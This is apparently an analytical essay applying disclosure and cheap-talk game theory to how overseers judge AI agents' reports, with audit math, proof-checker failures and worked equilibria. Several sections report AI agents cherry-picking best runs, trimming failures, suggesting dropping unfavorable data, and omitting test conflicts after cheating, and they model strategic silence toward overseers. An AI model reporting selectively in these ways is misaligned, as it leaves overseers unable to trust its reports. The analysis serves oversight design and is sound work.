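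The results for GPT-5.2 are more worrying for oversight. It disclosed 0.894 on the bare claim and 0.926 after a passed attestation, so proof increased disclosure only slightly. An overseer that treated agents' reports this way would give them little reason to provide proof.

### Visible reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. If an overseer reads it and finds a plan to misbehave, that is strong evidence against the agent. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence in the agent's favor, because the model may not have written down everything that shaped its action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading these texts alongside other safety methods, but warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile. In December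 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Explanations with occasional checks

Most reports from AI agents contain both claims that an overseer could check and explanations that it could not. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies a format that separates the two. The agent submits a short text and a few structured claims, which a program can compare with the facts. The overseer checks the claims only some of the time, because every check uses resources.

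Suppose a dishonest agent gains V if the overseer accepts a bad proposal and loses L if the overseer catches it, which happens with probability p. If a false report costs as much to write as a true one, lying does not pay when

p ≥ V / (V + L)

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, the overseer has to catch one false report in three. If the loss is 4, catching one in five is enough, so the overseer can check less often when the penalty is larger.

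Bańka and Chudziak then ran an experiment with two agents built on GPT-4.1, a trader that proposes trades and a risk manager that accepts or rejects them. The trader made structured claims about whether the trade was a hedge or speculation, whether its risk and its exposure to price changes were within limits, and how confident the trader was. Each setting had 200 episodes, repeated with five random seeds. The main results are for trades that complied with the limits but were close to them.

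When the trader could submit claims, the risk manager approved more than 96 percent of these trades, however often it audited. When the trader could submit only the trade, the manager approved about 9 percent without audits and none with constant audits. At an audit probability of 0.3, the two agents' combined payoff averaged 1.61 per episode with claims and 0.13 without. In every setting, at most 1.2 percent of the trades the manager approved broke the limits.

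Much of this difference follows from the researchers' rule that the risk manager had to reject any borderline trade that came without claims. Traders in the silent condition had no way to make claims, so the manager had to reject all their borderline trades.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that audits kept the trader honest. Approval was just as high without audits, and bad approvals stayed below 1 percent. Bańka and Chudziak write that the trader was more deceptive without audits, but their tables contain no figure for this. In their tests of different incentives, the audit probability was 0.3, so the chance of catching a false report could not exceed 0.3. By their inequality, deterrence required that chance to be at least 1/3 when the gain was 1 and the loss 2, and at least 2/3 when the gain was 2 and the loss 1. Yet bad approvals were only 0.2 and 0.4 percent. Something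 other than the fear of audits probably kept them rare, perhaps GPT-4.1's default behavior.

### Why "I know of no other bug" is cheap talk

An agent that has found a bug can prove it by handing over a test that fails. It cannot prove that it knows of no other bugs, because an agent that did know of another could show the overseer the same evidence and leave that bug out. Similarly, an agent can prove that it has a skill by demonstrating it, but cannot prove that it lacks one, since it could be hiding the skill.

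This asymmetry can prevent unraveling. Suppose half of all agents know of a serious bug in their work, which makes it worth 0.2, and the other half have sound work worth 0.8. Agents in the first group can prove that there is a bug, but doing so would lower their approval to 0.2, so they say nothing. Agents in the second group want to distinguish themselves but have no proof that their work is sound. The overseer therefore gives everyone 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.09. Now suppose agents can easily run a test that only sound work can pass. Those with sound work attach the result and get 0.8, those who stay silent get 0.2, and the overseer's loss falls to zero. Skepticism works in the second case because the agents who want to disclose can prove that their work is sound.

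Some negative claims about the work itself can be proved. For example, a machine-checked proof can rule out a race condition between two login operations by covering every order in which they can run. The overseer then doesn't need to ask what the agent knows about race conditions. But the proof covers only the stated property, and it depends on the checker being correct.

Lean can accept a false proof if there is a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks each proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of such a bug. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and that the developers released a fix an hour after his report. The release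 notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) list three flaws of this kind that testers found with AI, and more may remain.

Using a second, independent checker reduces the risk of checker error. The site Artificial Wasteland ran six checkers on its own 26 Lean files, and all six accepted every file (*The Footprint Moved*). But thirteen statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved. In that small sample, overstated descriptions of the proofs were a bigger problem than checker errors.

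An overseer can also ask for claims with a narrower scope. "None of the tests I ran failed" is a negative claim, but the overseer can check it against a complete log because the list of tests is finite. The log will not show a bug that the agent noticed while reading the code and never wrote down, so the overseer has to estimate how often similar agents leave such bugs unreported. In the example above, if only one agent in ten knew of a bug, the right approval for silence would be 0.74 instead of 0.5.

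## Why disclosure stops short of complete

An agent that can prove its work is sound may still say nothing. Unraveling continues only while the best of the silent agents gains by disclosing, and several ordinary facts about tests and agents can remove that gain. The overseer then has to estimate how much bad work goes undisclosed, and whether changing how the agent works would reveal it.

### When proof has a price

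Let quality again be equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and let proof cost the agent an amount c. The agent may have to pay for computing time, or the proof may give away a trade secret. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that senders with poor news then keep quiet. Call t the quality at which an agent is indifferent. Proof earns it t − c, and silence earns it the average of everything below t, which is t/2:

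t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If disclosure reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1, every agent with quality below 0.2 stays silent and gets approval of 0.1. An agent with quality 0.15 could prove its quality, but its payoff would then be only 0.05.

The overseer loses little because, although it cannot distinguish among the silent fifth of agents, their qualities all lie within 0.2 of one another. Its expected loss is t³/12, or about 0.0007, compared with 0.083 if nobody disclosed. The agents lose more, because average approval is still 1/2 but four agents in five lose 0.1 by proving their quality. Before they knew how their work had turned out, the agents would have preferred that nobody could prove anything.

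Cheaper proof lowers the threshold for disclosure. But if the overseer paid for every agent's proof, and counted money and errors in the same units, it would spend 0.1 per agent to avoid a loss of 0.0007. It does better to accept that some agents won't disclose, unless mistakes about poor work do far more harm than this model assumes, as they might with login code. Building one test environment that every agent can use is a better investment than paying for each proof. Expensive proof is a larger problem. At a cost of 0.3 the threshold is 0.6, and at 0.5 or more no agent discloses.

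### When the agent may have nothing to show

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) introduces a receiver who doubts whether the sender knows anything. Its example is Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general, who testified to the Senate in the spring of 2007 about his dismissal of nine federal prosecutors and answered 64 times in a four-hour hearing that he could not recall. An overseer likewise doubts whether an agent knows anything when the agent reports that its test environment crashed.

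Ronald Dye analyzed this doubt in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended his analysis in 1988. In their model proof is free, but the agent has evidence only with probability p. An agent without evidence cannot prove that it has none. If silence earns approval of t, agents with evidence of quality below t will keep quiet too. The silent group then contains a share 1 − p of all agents who have no evidence, with average quality 1/2, and a share pt who are hiding it, with average quality t/2. Correct beliefs require that

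t = [(1 − p) · 1/2 + pt · t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

t = s / (1 + s)

The share of agents who keep quiet also turns out to be s, and a fraction 1 − s of them are hiding something.

| Chance that the agent has evidence | Threshold, and approval for silence | Agents who keep quiet | Silent agents who are hiding evidence |
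|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 1/6 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 1/11 | 10% | 90% |

A small chance that an agent has no evidence therefore lets many agents withhold theirs. When 4 percent have no evidence, 20 percent of all agents stay silent. The agents without evidence do work worth 1/2 on average, but the overseer values it at 1/6. The rarer crashes become, the worse the overseer treats an agent whose environment did crash. This is justified because, when crashes are rare, most agents who report one are lying. At p = 0.75 the overseer's expected loss is 1/27. It would still be 1/48 if every informed agent disclosed, because the overseer would know nothing about the rest.

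Agents' reports show a milder version of this pattern. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 44 model versions on tasks in which a faulty test conflicted with the instructions and an agent could cheat to pass the test. After correction for errors in the automatic scoring, about 83 percent of final reports mentioned the conflict when the agent had not cheated, and about 51 percent did when it had.

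Silence about the test is therefore a warning sign but not proof of cheating. If one agent in five cheats, the chance that a given agent cheated rises from 20 to 42 percent when its report omits the conflict. An overseer who treated every omission as proof would be wrong more often than right. Omission should become stronger evidence over time, though, because honest agents are disclosing the conflict more often. By the uncorrected scoring, the share of honest reports that mentioned it rose from 54.6 percent for versions released before July 2026 to 87.2 percent for later ones.

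Hummel and colleagues proved that full disclosure almost always fails when the receiver has any doubt of this kind, even if sender and receiver agree about some decisions. They also showed that, when the two always disagree and the sender's preferred decision responds weakly enough to the truth, disclosure approaches completeness as the doubt shrinks. It does so slowly because s is a square root, so an overseer who cuts crashes by three quarters only halves the number of silent agents. A tamper-proof session log works better because it rules out false reports of a crash, and the remaining silence then unravels completely.

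### Costs the overseer cannot see

Bertomeu and colleagues combine these two problems by treating ignorance as an infinite cost of disclosure. In their model the sender knows its own cost and the receiver knows only how costs vary from one sender to another. An agent discloses if its quality minus its cost is at least S, the approval for silence, so in equilibrium

S = E[q | q < S + c]

The model gives a disclosure threshold of 2c if everyone has the same cost of disclosing, c, and Dye's threshold if that cost is zero with probability p and infinite otherwise.

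In their model, full disclosure can also survive a cost. When the lowest possible quality is zero, full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when no agent's cost exceeds the quality of its work. A fixed cost of 0.1 violates this condition for work worth less than 0.1. Suppose instead that better work needs more tests, so that proof costs 40 percent of the work's value. If everyone below some cutoff t stays silent, a silent agent gets t/2, while the agent at the cutoff keeps 0.6t if it discloses. Since 0.6t is more than t/2 for any positive cutoff, that agent discloses, and the silent group shrinks to nothing.

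If proof uses up 60 percent of t, the agent at the cutoff keeps only 0.4t, so more and more agents stay silent until none disclose. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because any proof is worthwhile if the overseer gives zero for silence. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the parties will settle on the equilibrium with less disclosure. Silent agents could propose the more favorable interpretation of their silence, and the overseer would have reason to believe them because exactly the agents who fit that interpretation would benefit from proposing it.

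The possibility of very bad outcomes can also keep disclosure going. If code can do unlimited damage, quality has no lower bound. In one example, the probability of damage falls by a constant proportion with each further unit, and the average quality below any negative cutoff is exactly 1 lower than the cutoff. An agent at such a cutoff gains 1 by separating itself from those below, so a disclosure cost of less than 1 cannot sustain a silent group. Disasters are much rarer under a normal distribution. As the cutoff falls, the average below it approaches the cutoff, and the gain eventually becomes too small to cover the cost.

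Bertomeu and colleagues tested their model on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could issue an earnings forecast. If disclosure had the same fixed cost for every company, none would publish a forecast below a certain level, yet many published bad news. The estimated costs averaged 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a standard deviation of 4.0. If costs follow a normal distribution, as the estimate assumes, about a third were negative, meaning that the company gained by disclosing, whether its news was good or bad. The figures also depend on the assumption that a company's cost is unrelated to how good its news is.

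An overseer who sees bad news from some agents should therefore not conclude that the silent ones have nothing to hide, because those that disclosed it may simply have needed fewer resources to run the test. Uncertainty about how much each agent needs can itself reduce disclosure when the test takes few resources on average, because an agent with bad results can pass for one that lacked the resources to run it. If the overseer sets each agent's computing budget and records how much the agent has used, the agent can no longer use that excuse.

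### Tests the agent does not run and risks it should not take

An agent often chooses whether to gather evidence. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied this choice in 1985, for a seller who can test a product and then disclose the result or claim not to have tested. Suppose an agent does not yet know q and can learn it from a test that lowers its payoff by k. If it must report every result, its approval after testing averages 1/2. If the overseer can see that it has not tested, the agent also gets 1/2 without testing and avoids the loss of k, so it will not test.

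The agent has more reason to test if it may hide the result and the overseer cannot see whether it tested. It can then show any result above S, the approval it gets for silence, and hide the rest. That option is worth (1 − S)²/2. If the overseer believes that nobody tests, S is 1/2 and the option is worth 1/8, so agents will test whenever the cost is below 1/8. The overseer can work this out and concludes that silent agents are hiding bad results. Unraveling follows, and the overseer learns more than it would if agents had to report their results.

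When the test costs between 1/8 and 1/2, the outcome depends on what the overseer expects. Agents have no reason to test if the overseer assumes that they don't, but they do test if it gives untested work no credit, because the option to test is then worth 1/2. An overseer that imposes a duty to report should therefore also require the test or run it itself.

An agent that tests its code can still choose a test that reveals little. Suppose that code is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that the overseer accepts it if it is at least 80 percent likely to be sound. With a perfect test, the overseer would accept the code half the time. But the agent can pick a test that sound code always passes and flawed code passes one time in four. Code that passes is then exactly 80 percent likely to be sound, so the overseer accepts it, and this happens 62.5 percent of the time. A fifth of the accepted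 code is flawed, even though the agent has hidden nothing.

Escudé found that the receiver does best when the sender can fake any evidence short of conclusive proof of the good state. An agent in that position gains nothing from a test that leaves room for doubt, so it runs the perfect one. An overseer who accepts weak tests gives the agent a reason not to run strong ones. The model assumes that a perfect test exists and takes no resources to run, which fits a small program with a machine-checked proof better than a large program.

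Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, added Dye's problem to this choice. His sender designs a test that produces usable evidence only some of the time, and can always claim to have none. When the test often fails to produce evidence, the sender chooses one that reports only pass or fail. It would hide bad results anyway, so it doesn't need detail about them. Grouping good results with excellent ones helps the sender because it doesn't know the receiver's exact standard. When the test produces evidence more often, the sender reveals exact results in the middle of the range. An overseer who receives only pass-or-fail results from tests that an agent wrote should ask for the underlying scores or supply the tests.

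The power to hide results can also lead an agent to choose worse projects. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. These could be a small patch and an ambitious rewrite. The observer does not see the choice, and the agent obtains proof of the outcome only with some probability, say 1/2. The patch is better, since the rewrite is worth only 3 on average.

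Yet the agent will not choose the patch. If the overseer expected the patch, the agent would earn 4 by staying silent. It could then secretly attempt the rewrite, showing a 6 and hiding a 0, and average 4.5. The overseer must therefore expect the rewrite, which lowers the agent's payoff from silence to 2. The agent then averages 3 with either project, so it has no reason to switch back to the patch. It ends up with 3 instead of 4 because it cannot convince the overseer that it would not attempt the rewrite. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that, in general, such incentives can destroy almost half of the best project's value but never more than half.

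The distortion disappears if the overseer is equally likely to see good and bad results. An overseer can arrange this by inspecting a random sample of finished tasks itself, whatever the agent reports. A rival who wants to expose bad results, and is as likely as the agent to have evidence, has the same effect. But if the rival has better access to evidence than the agent, the agent becomes too cautious.

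### The best of many results

A single pass may be impressive or worthless, depending on how many tests the agent ran. If flawed code passes each test by mistake 5 percent of the time, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 independent tests is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An agent with flawed code will therefore usually have a pass to show. In this example, sound code passes each test 90 percent of the time, and the overseer initially thinks the code is equally likely to be sound or flawed. The overseer has time to look at only one result, and the agent shows a pass.

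| What the overseer believes | Chance that the code is sound |
|---|---|
| The agent ran 1 test | 95% |
| The agent ran 20 tests | 61% |
| The agent ran 1 or 20 tests, each equally likely | 73% |

An overseer that knows how many tests an agent ran can discount a pass by the right amount and, if it can look at more results, ask for the unreported ones. An overseer that does not know the number can only apply an average discount, which is too harsh for an agent that ran one test and too lenient for an agent that ran 20. Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, found the same division among senders with large data sets. Senders with relatively little data lose from the receiver's suspicion even if they disclose everything, while those with a lot of data and a poor product benefit from leaving out observations.

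Senders in Gao's model trim their data to match what a better product would have produced, rather than deleting every bad result. For example, an agent whose code passes 60 percent of the time runs it 150 times and gets 90 passes and 60 failures. If it leaves out 50 of the failures, it reports 90 passes and 10 failures, which is what code with a 90 percent pass rate would typically produce in 100 runs. An overseer therefore can't infer from a few reported failures that the report is complete. The imitation takes more runs than an honest agent with the better code would have, so it stops working as the overseer becomes certain how many runs took place.

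A rule against picking out individual results does not stop an agent from hiding bad ones if it can choose where its record begins. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, a hedge fund manager has to show an unbroken trading record up to the present but can choose its starting date. However long the record is, investors cannot rule out earlier losses. Similarly, if a coding agent submits a log that starts at its last restart, its overseer cannot rule out failures before then.

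AI agents have already selected results in this way. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a study by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to improve machine-learning methods. The agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports tests of two systems that carry out research and write papers. Both favored experiments with high scores on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak.

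Agents also make it easier for their users to select favorable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked whether the result was statistically significant in any seven-day period. In a number of sessions, the agent itself suggested techniques such as removing readings from unfavorable days. Each extra comparison took almost no effort, and the team now audits completed sessions for such searches.

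Other agents have behaved better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two projects in which researchers reviewed all of the agents' code and model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results, although 7 of 11 people asked had expected them to cherry-pick. Two projects are too few to show how common selective reporting is, but they show that an agent able to report selectively does not always do so.

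Some selection may not be strategic. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) traced overly positive papers to agents that relied on summary files from earlier stages instead of the raw logs. The summaries had left out the failures. An overseer should discount such a paper as heavily as one that omits failures strategically, but threatening the agent with low approval may not help if the agent writing the paper never sees the failures, whereas giving it the raw logs might.

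Recording every run is the most direct remedy for both deliberate and accidental selection. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether research by AI systems contained flaws such as selective reporting. Its accuracy rose from 51 percent, about chance, when it had only the finished paper to 74 percent when it also had the logs and code. The overseer can also fix the number of runs before work begins. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that people can otherwise adjust after seeing results, including how often to retry a failed response, how many samples to collect and whether to mention pilot studies.

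The record must also show which run produced which number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files accepted at least 87 percent of these misattributed numbers. The researchers' stricter program was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable, so an overseer who treated them all as false would have rejected many accurate claims.

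### When the overseer does not know what the agent wants

A complete record reveals bad results whether or not the agent wants to disclose them. Without one, the overseer has to reason from the agent's aims, which it may not know. There may then be no worst-case type for the overseer to assume when the agent is silent. Full disclosure depends on there being such a type, a condition that Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter introduced in 1997.

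Suppose that every agent knows q and can prove it for free. Half of them want as much approval as possible, and the other half want as little. An agent that stays silent then gets approval of 1/2. Those that want more approval hide any quality below 1/2, and those that want less hide any quality above it. Half of all agents stay silent, and the overseer learns nothing about the quality of their work from their silence.

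Disclosure can be incomplete even when few agents want low approval. If one agent in ten does, silent agents receive approval of 1/4, and 30 percent of agents stay silent. The few agents hiding good work raise the average quality of the silent group, which protects the many hiding bad work. Gao proved that full disclosure is impossible whenever the receiver is unsure which way the sender leans and the possible leanings are strong enough.

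Which qualities an agent hides depends on how much it cares about the truth. Suppose an agent's bias is small and fixed, so that it wants approval either 0.1 above the true quality or 0.1 below it, with equal probability. Silence again earns 0.5. An upward-biased agent with quality 0.4 stays silent, because 0.5 is exactly the approval it wants. If its quality is 0.1, it wants 0.2, and it would rather prove 0.1 than have the overseer believe 0.5. It hides only qualities between 0.3 and 0.5, and a downward-biased agent hides only those between 0.5 and 0.7. Both disclose very high and very low qualities, which the overseer most needs to know.

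An agent that wants the same approval whatever the quality behaves in the opposite way. If it wants 0.6 and would get 0.5 by staying silent, it will prove only qualities between 0.5 and 0.7 and hide anything worse or better. Such an agent might be trying to avoid attention. Hummel and colleagues found a similar pattern when the overseer knows the agent's aims but not whether it has evidence. In their example, quality ranges from −50 to 50, half of all agents have evidence, and the agent wants the overseer to respond to the truth only about half as strongly as the overseer would. In one equilibrium, agents with evidence disclose only qualities between −0.05 and 4.20.

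The overseer can often address the problem of unknown aims by changing what agents stand to gain. If the best performers get the hardest assignments, some agents may have reason to look mediocre. Assigning later tasks at random removes that reason, so the overseer can again treat silence as bad news. This works only for motives that the overseer's own rules created. An agent that hides its abilities because of something it learned in training will keep hiding them.

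## How much an unverifiable claim can convey

An agent knows some things about its work that it has no evidence to prove. It may have noticed a bug while reading the code, or it may suspect that its design will be hard to maintain. The overseer then has only the agent's word. How much the agent's claims convey depends on how much its interests differ from the overseer's and on what the overseer asks about.

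### An agent that always wants more approval

The coding agent of the earlier sections wants as much approval as it can get, whatever the quality of its work. If agents can't prove anything, and the message "excellent" brings approval of 0.7 while "adequate" brings 0.4, every agent sends "excellent", even those with terrible code. So in equilibrium, all the messages that agents use must bring the same approval. Approval equals expected quality, which averages 1/2 over all agents, so each of these messages brings approval of 1/2, the same as the overseer would have given without asking. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) gives this proof in one sentence.

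The same agent would have revealed its quality exactly if it had hard evidence. Since the agent can only talk, the overseer's expected loss stays at 1/12, the same as if the overseer knew nothing about the agent's quality.

The proof assumes that the agent ranks levels of approval in the same way at every quality and that the overseer chooses only a single level of approval. Talk can convey something if either assumption is changed.

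### A bias of fixed size

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. In the standard worked example the two sides' losses are

overseer: (a − q)²

agent: (a − q − b)²

An agent whose work has quality q therefore wants approval of q + b. A coding agent might have such aims if it is rewarded for approval but penalized if its code fails after deployment.

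Suppose b is 0.12. If the overseer believed every report, an agent with quality 0.5 would report 0.62. An overseer who expected this might subtract 0.12 from each report, but then the agent would report 0.74. The agent adds back whatever the overseer subtracts, so no fixed correction makes the reports reliable.

A yes-or-no question works better, though some agents below the quality it asks about will also answer "yes". Suppose the overseer asks whether quality is at least 0.5 and believes the answer. It gives approval of 0.25 for "no" and 0.75 for "yes", and each agent picks whichever is closer to the approval it wants. Agents with quality above 0.38 want more than 0.5, the midpoint, so they answer "yes". Once the overseer realizes this, it lowers approval to 0.19 for "no" and 0.69 for "yes". The midpoint is now 0.44, and agents with quality above 0.32 answer "yes". The cutoff keeps falling,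 by half as much each time, and settles at 0.26.

At that cutoff, "no" brings 0.13 and "yes" brings 0.63. An agent with quality 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent. Agents with worse work prefer "no", and those with better work prefer "yes". Neither side can gain by changing its behavior, and "yes" means "at least 0.26" whatever question was asked.

### How many different claims can survive

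The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let t be the boundary between two neighboring intervals of quality, the lower of length ℓ and the upper of length ℓ′. The overseer's best approval is the midpoint of each interval, t − ℓ/2 for the lower and t + ℓ′/2 for the upper. An agent exactly at the boundary wants t + b and must be indifferent between them:

(t + b) − (t − ℓ/2) = (t + ℓ′/2) − (t + b)

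ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to 1 when

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The lowest interval must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) works out the intervals for four values of the bias to test language models against them.

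| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Approval in each interval | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.011, 0.054, 0.137, 0.260, 0.423, 0.626, 0.869 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.007, 0.180, 0.673 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.130, 0.630 | 0.035 |
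| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.083 |

Even a very small bias greatly reduces precision. An agent that wants only 0.01 more than its work deserves can convey at most seven grades, and the bias must fall to about a quarter of that to double the number of grades.

At a bias of 0.25, an agent's claims stop conveying any information. An agent with worthless work wants approval of 0.25. It gets 0 if it admits the work is worthless and 0.5 if it passes for an average agent, so it misses its target by 0.25 either way. With any larger bias, it prefers to pass for average. Once even the worst agent won't admit how bad its work is, no other agent will admit to poor work either.

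Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, proves that no cleverer code could convey more than these intervals. For any two levels of approval that the overseer gives in equilibrium, agents below some quality t prefer the lower level and agents above t prefer the higher one, so the lower level is at most t. The agent at t wants t + b, which lies halfway between the two levels and at least b above the lower one. The higher level is therefore at least b above t + b. The two levels are at least 2b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1.

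### Why low claims are more precise

In the table, the intervals are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. With a bias of 0.04, the overseer learns from the lowest claim that quality is below 0.01, but from the highest only that quality is above 0.51. The intervals widen because agents want to look better than they are. Few are tempted to make a low claim that doesn't apply to them, but agents just below the range of a high claim are tempted to make it. They are deterred only if the claim would bring more approval than they want, even though they want to be overrated, and it brings that much only if its interval extends far upward.

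An overseer should therefore revise its estimate of quality more after an admission of weakness than after a favorable claim. If an agent with a bias of 0.12 admits that its code is weak, quality is in the bottom quarter of the range, whereas if it claims that the code is good, quality could be anywhere in the top three-quarters.

This vagueness leaves the agent worse off too. Average approval is 1/2 however much the overseer learns, so the agent's expected loss always equals the overseer's plus b². At a bias of 0.12, the agent's expected loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the overseer knew the truth. The agent would therefore commit to honesty if it could do so before seeing how its work turned out, but afterwards it has a reason to exaggerate, and the overseer knows this.

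Unverifiable claims convey a fact more easily when its possible values are far apart. In the earlier example with qualities of 1 to 5, suppose the agent wants approval 0.4 above the true quality. An agent with work of quality 3 misses its target by 0.4 if it tells the truth and by 0.6 if it claims a 4, so honest reports are an equilibrium. If the bias is 0.6 instead, claiming a 4 brings the agent closer to its target, and honest reports are no longer an equilibrium. An overseer may therefore get an honest answer about whether a database migration ran, even if the same agent's judgment of how clean the code is would be almost worthless. Rounding a continuous quality into a few grades doesn't have the same effect, because there are always agents just below each cutoff.

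### Babbling is always possible

Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the overseer ignores every message, the agent loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to its work, and the overseer is then right to ignore them. Milgrom could rule out such an equilibrium in his disclosure game because a buyer has to believe proof, whereas an overseer doesn't have to believe an unverifiable claim.

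There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from one, which is babbling, up to the finest division. Crawford and Sobel's proof of this contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, but the result holds. An agent with a bias of 0.01 and its overseer could settle on any number of intervals from one to seven. Empty reports therefore don't show that an agent's interests are far from the overseer's, since the two may have settled on babbling, where the reports carry no information and the overseer ignores them.

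There are reasons to expect a more informative equilibrium than babbling. Before the agent knows its quality, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Wolitzky also presents a 2008 argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel about the agent with the worst work. At a bias of 0.12, this agent wants approval of 0.12. Babbling gives it 0.5, so it would rather admit that its work is worthless and get 0. An overseer who knows that agents want to look better than they are might well believe this admission, and babbling would then no longer be an equilibrium. With two intervals, the worst agent gets 0.13, which is so close to what it wants that it has no reason to admit anything. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that misreporting makes the agent very slightly worse off.

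### Why more detail does not help

In this model, an overseer who gets a vague answer learns nothing more from a longer one that can't be checked. This is because, as Wolitzky explains, any message can be replaced by the level of approval it brings, and two messages that bring the same approval are effectively the same. At a bias of 0.12, at most two levels of approval are possible, so a twenty-page report can convey no more than "yes" or "no".

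Finer grades don't last either. Suppose the overseer asks the agent to call its work poor, fair or good, with cutoffs at 1/3 and 2/3, and the two sides adjust to each other as they did with the yes-or-no question. Both cutoffs fall. After five rounds no agent calls its work poor, and "fair" eventually comes to mean anything below 0.26. The grades rise even though the agents' aims have not changed, and clearer instructions would lead to the same result. An overseer watching this might wrongly conclude that the agents had become less honest or that the instructions were unclear.

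Detail helps when it makes a claim verifiable, as when an agent that claims to have handled the edge cases attaches a test for each. Where no such test exists, the overseer can reduce the agent's bias. Cutting it from 0.12 to 0.04 lowers the overseer's expected loss from 0.035 to 0.013. The overseer can also delegate, by committing to grant whatever approval the agent chooses. Its expected loss is then b², or 0.014 at the original bias of 0.12.

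These limits apply to an agent that pursues its aims without scruple. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested revealed more than the limits allow, but an overseer would be unwise to count on the same openness from an agent trained harder to win approval.

### Comparisons across several issues

An agent that wants approval regardless of the truth will use two different messages only if both serve it equally well. This condition makes talk useless when the overseer has a single level of approval to give, but messages can still convey information when the overseer judges several things at once.

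Suppose the agent has written two modules whose qualities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The overseer approves each separately, and the agent wants the highest possible total. If the agent says which module is better, the overseer expects that one to have quality 2/3 and the other 1/3. The total is 1 whichever module the agent names, so the agent gains nothing by lying. The overseer's expected loss on each module falls from 1/12 to 1/18, even though the agent would exaggerate without limit if asked about either module alone.

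Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, proved that some credible comparison exists whenever there are at least two issues, provided that the sender's preferences over the receiver's estimates are continuous, known to the receiver and independent of the truth. Suppose the qualities of the two modules are a point in a square, and the agent reports which side of a line through the center the point is on. The agent may prefer to report one side. If the line is rotated half a turn around the center, the two sides change places, so the agent prefers the opposite report. At some angle in between, it must be indifferent and so has no reason to lie. The argument needs at least two issues because with only one, the line shrinks to a single point on a scale, which can't be rotated.

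This works even if the agent cares four times as much about the first module as about the second. In a plain comparison, such an agent would always call the first module better, but the line can be tilted to compensate. In equilibrium, if the agent praises the first module, the overseer raises that module's approval only from 0.50 to 0.56 and cuts the second's to 0.26. If the agent praises the second module, the second's approval rises to 0.74 and the first's falls only to 0.44. Both reports are worth the same to the agent because the overseer discounts praise for the module the agent cares about more.

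More issues allow finer comparisons. If the agent ranks ten modules and cares about them equally, the overseer's expected loss on each falls to 1/66. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that when the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the estimates, as in these examples, talk can reveal almost everything except that sum. Under a ranking, approval for the ten modules adds up to 5 whether the agent did excellent work or botched all of them, so the overseer can't learn from the ranking that every module is bad.

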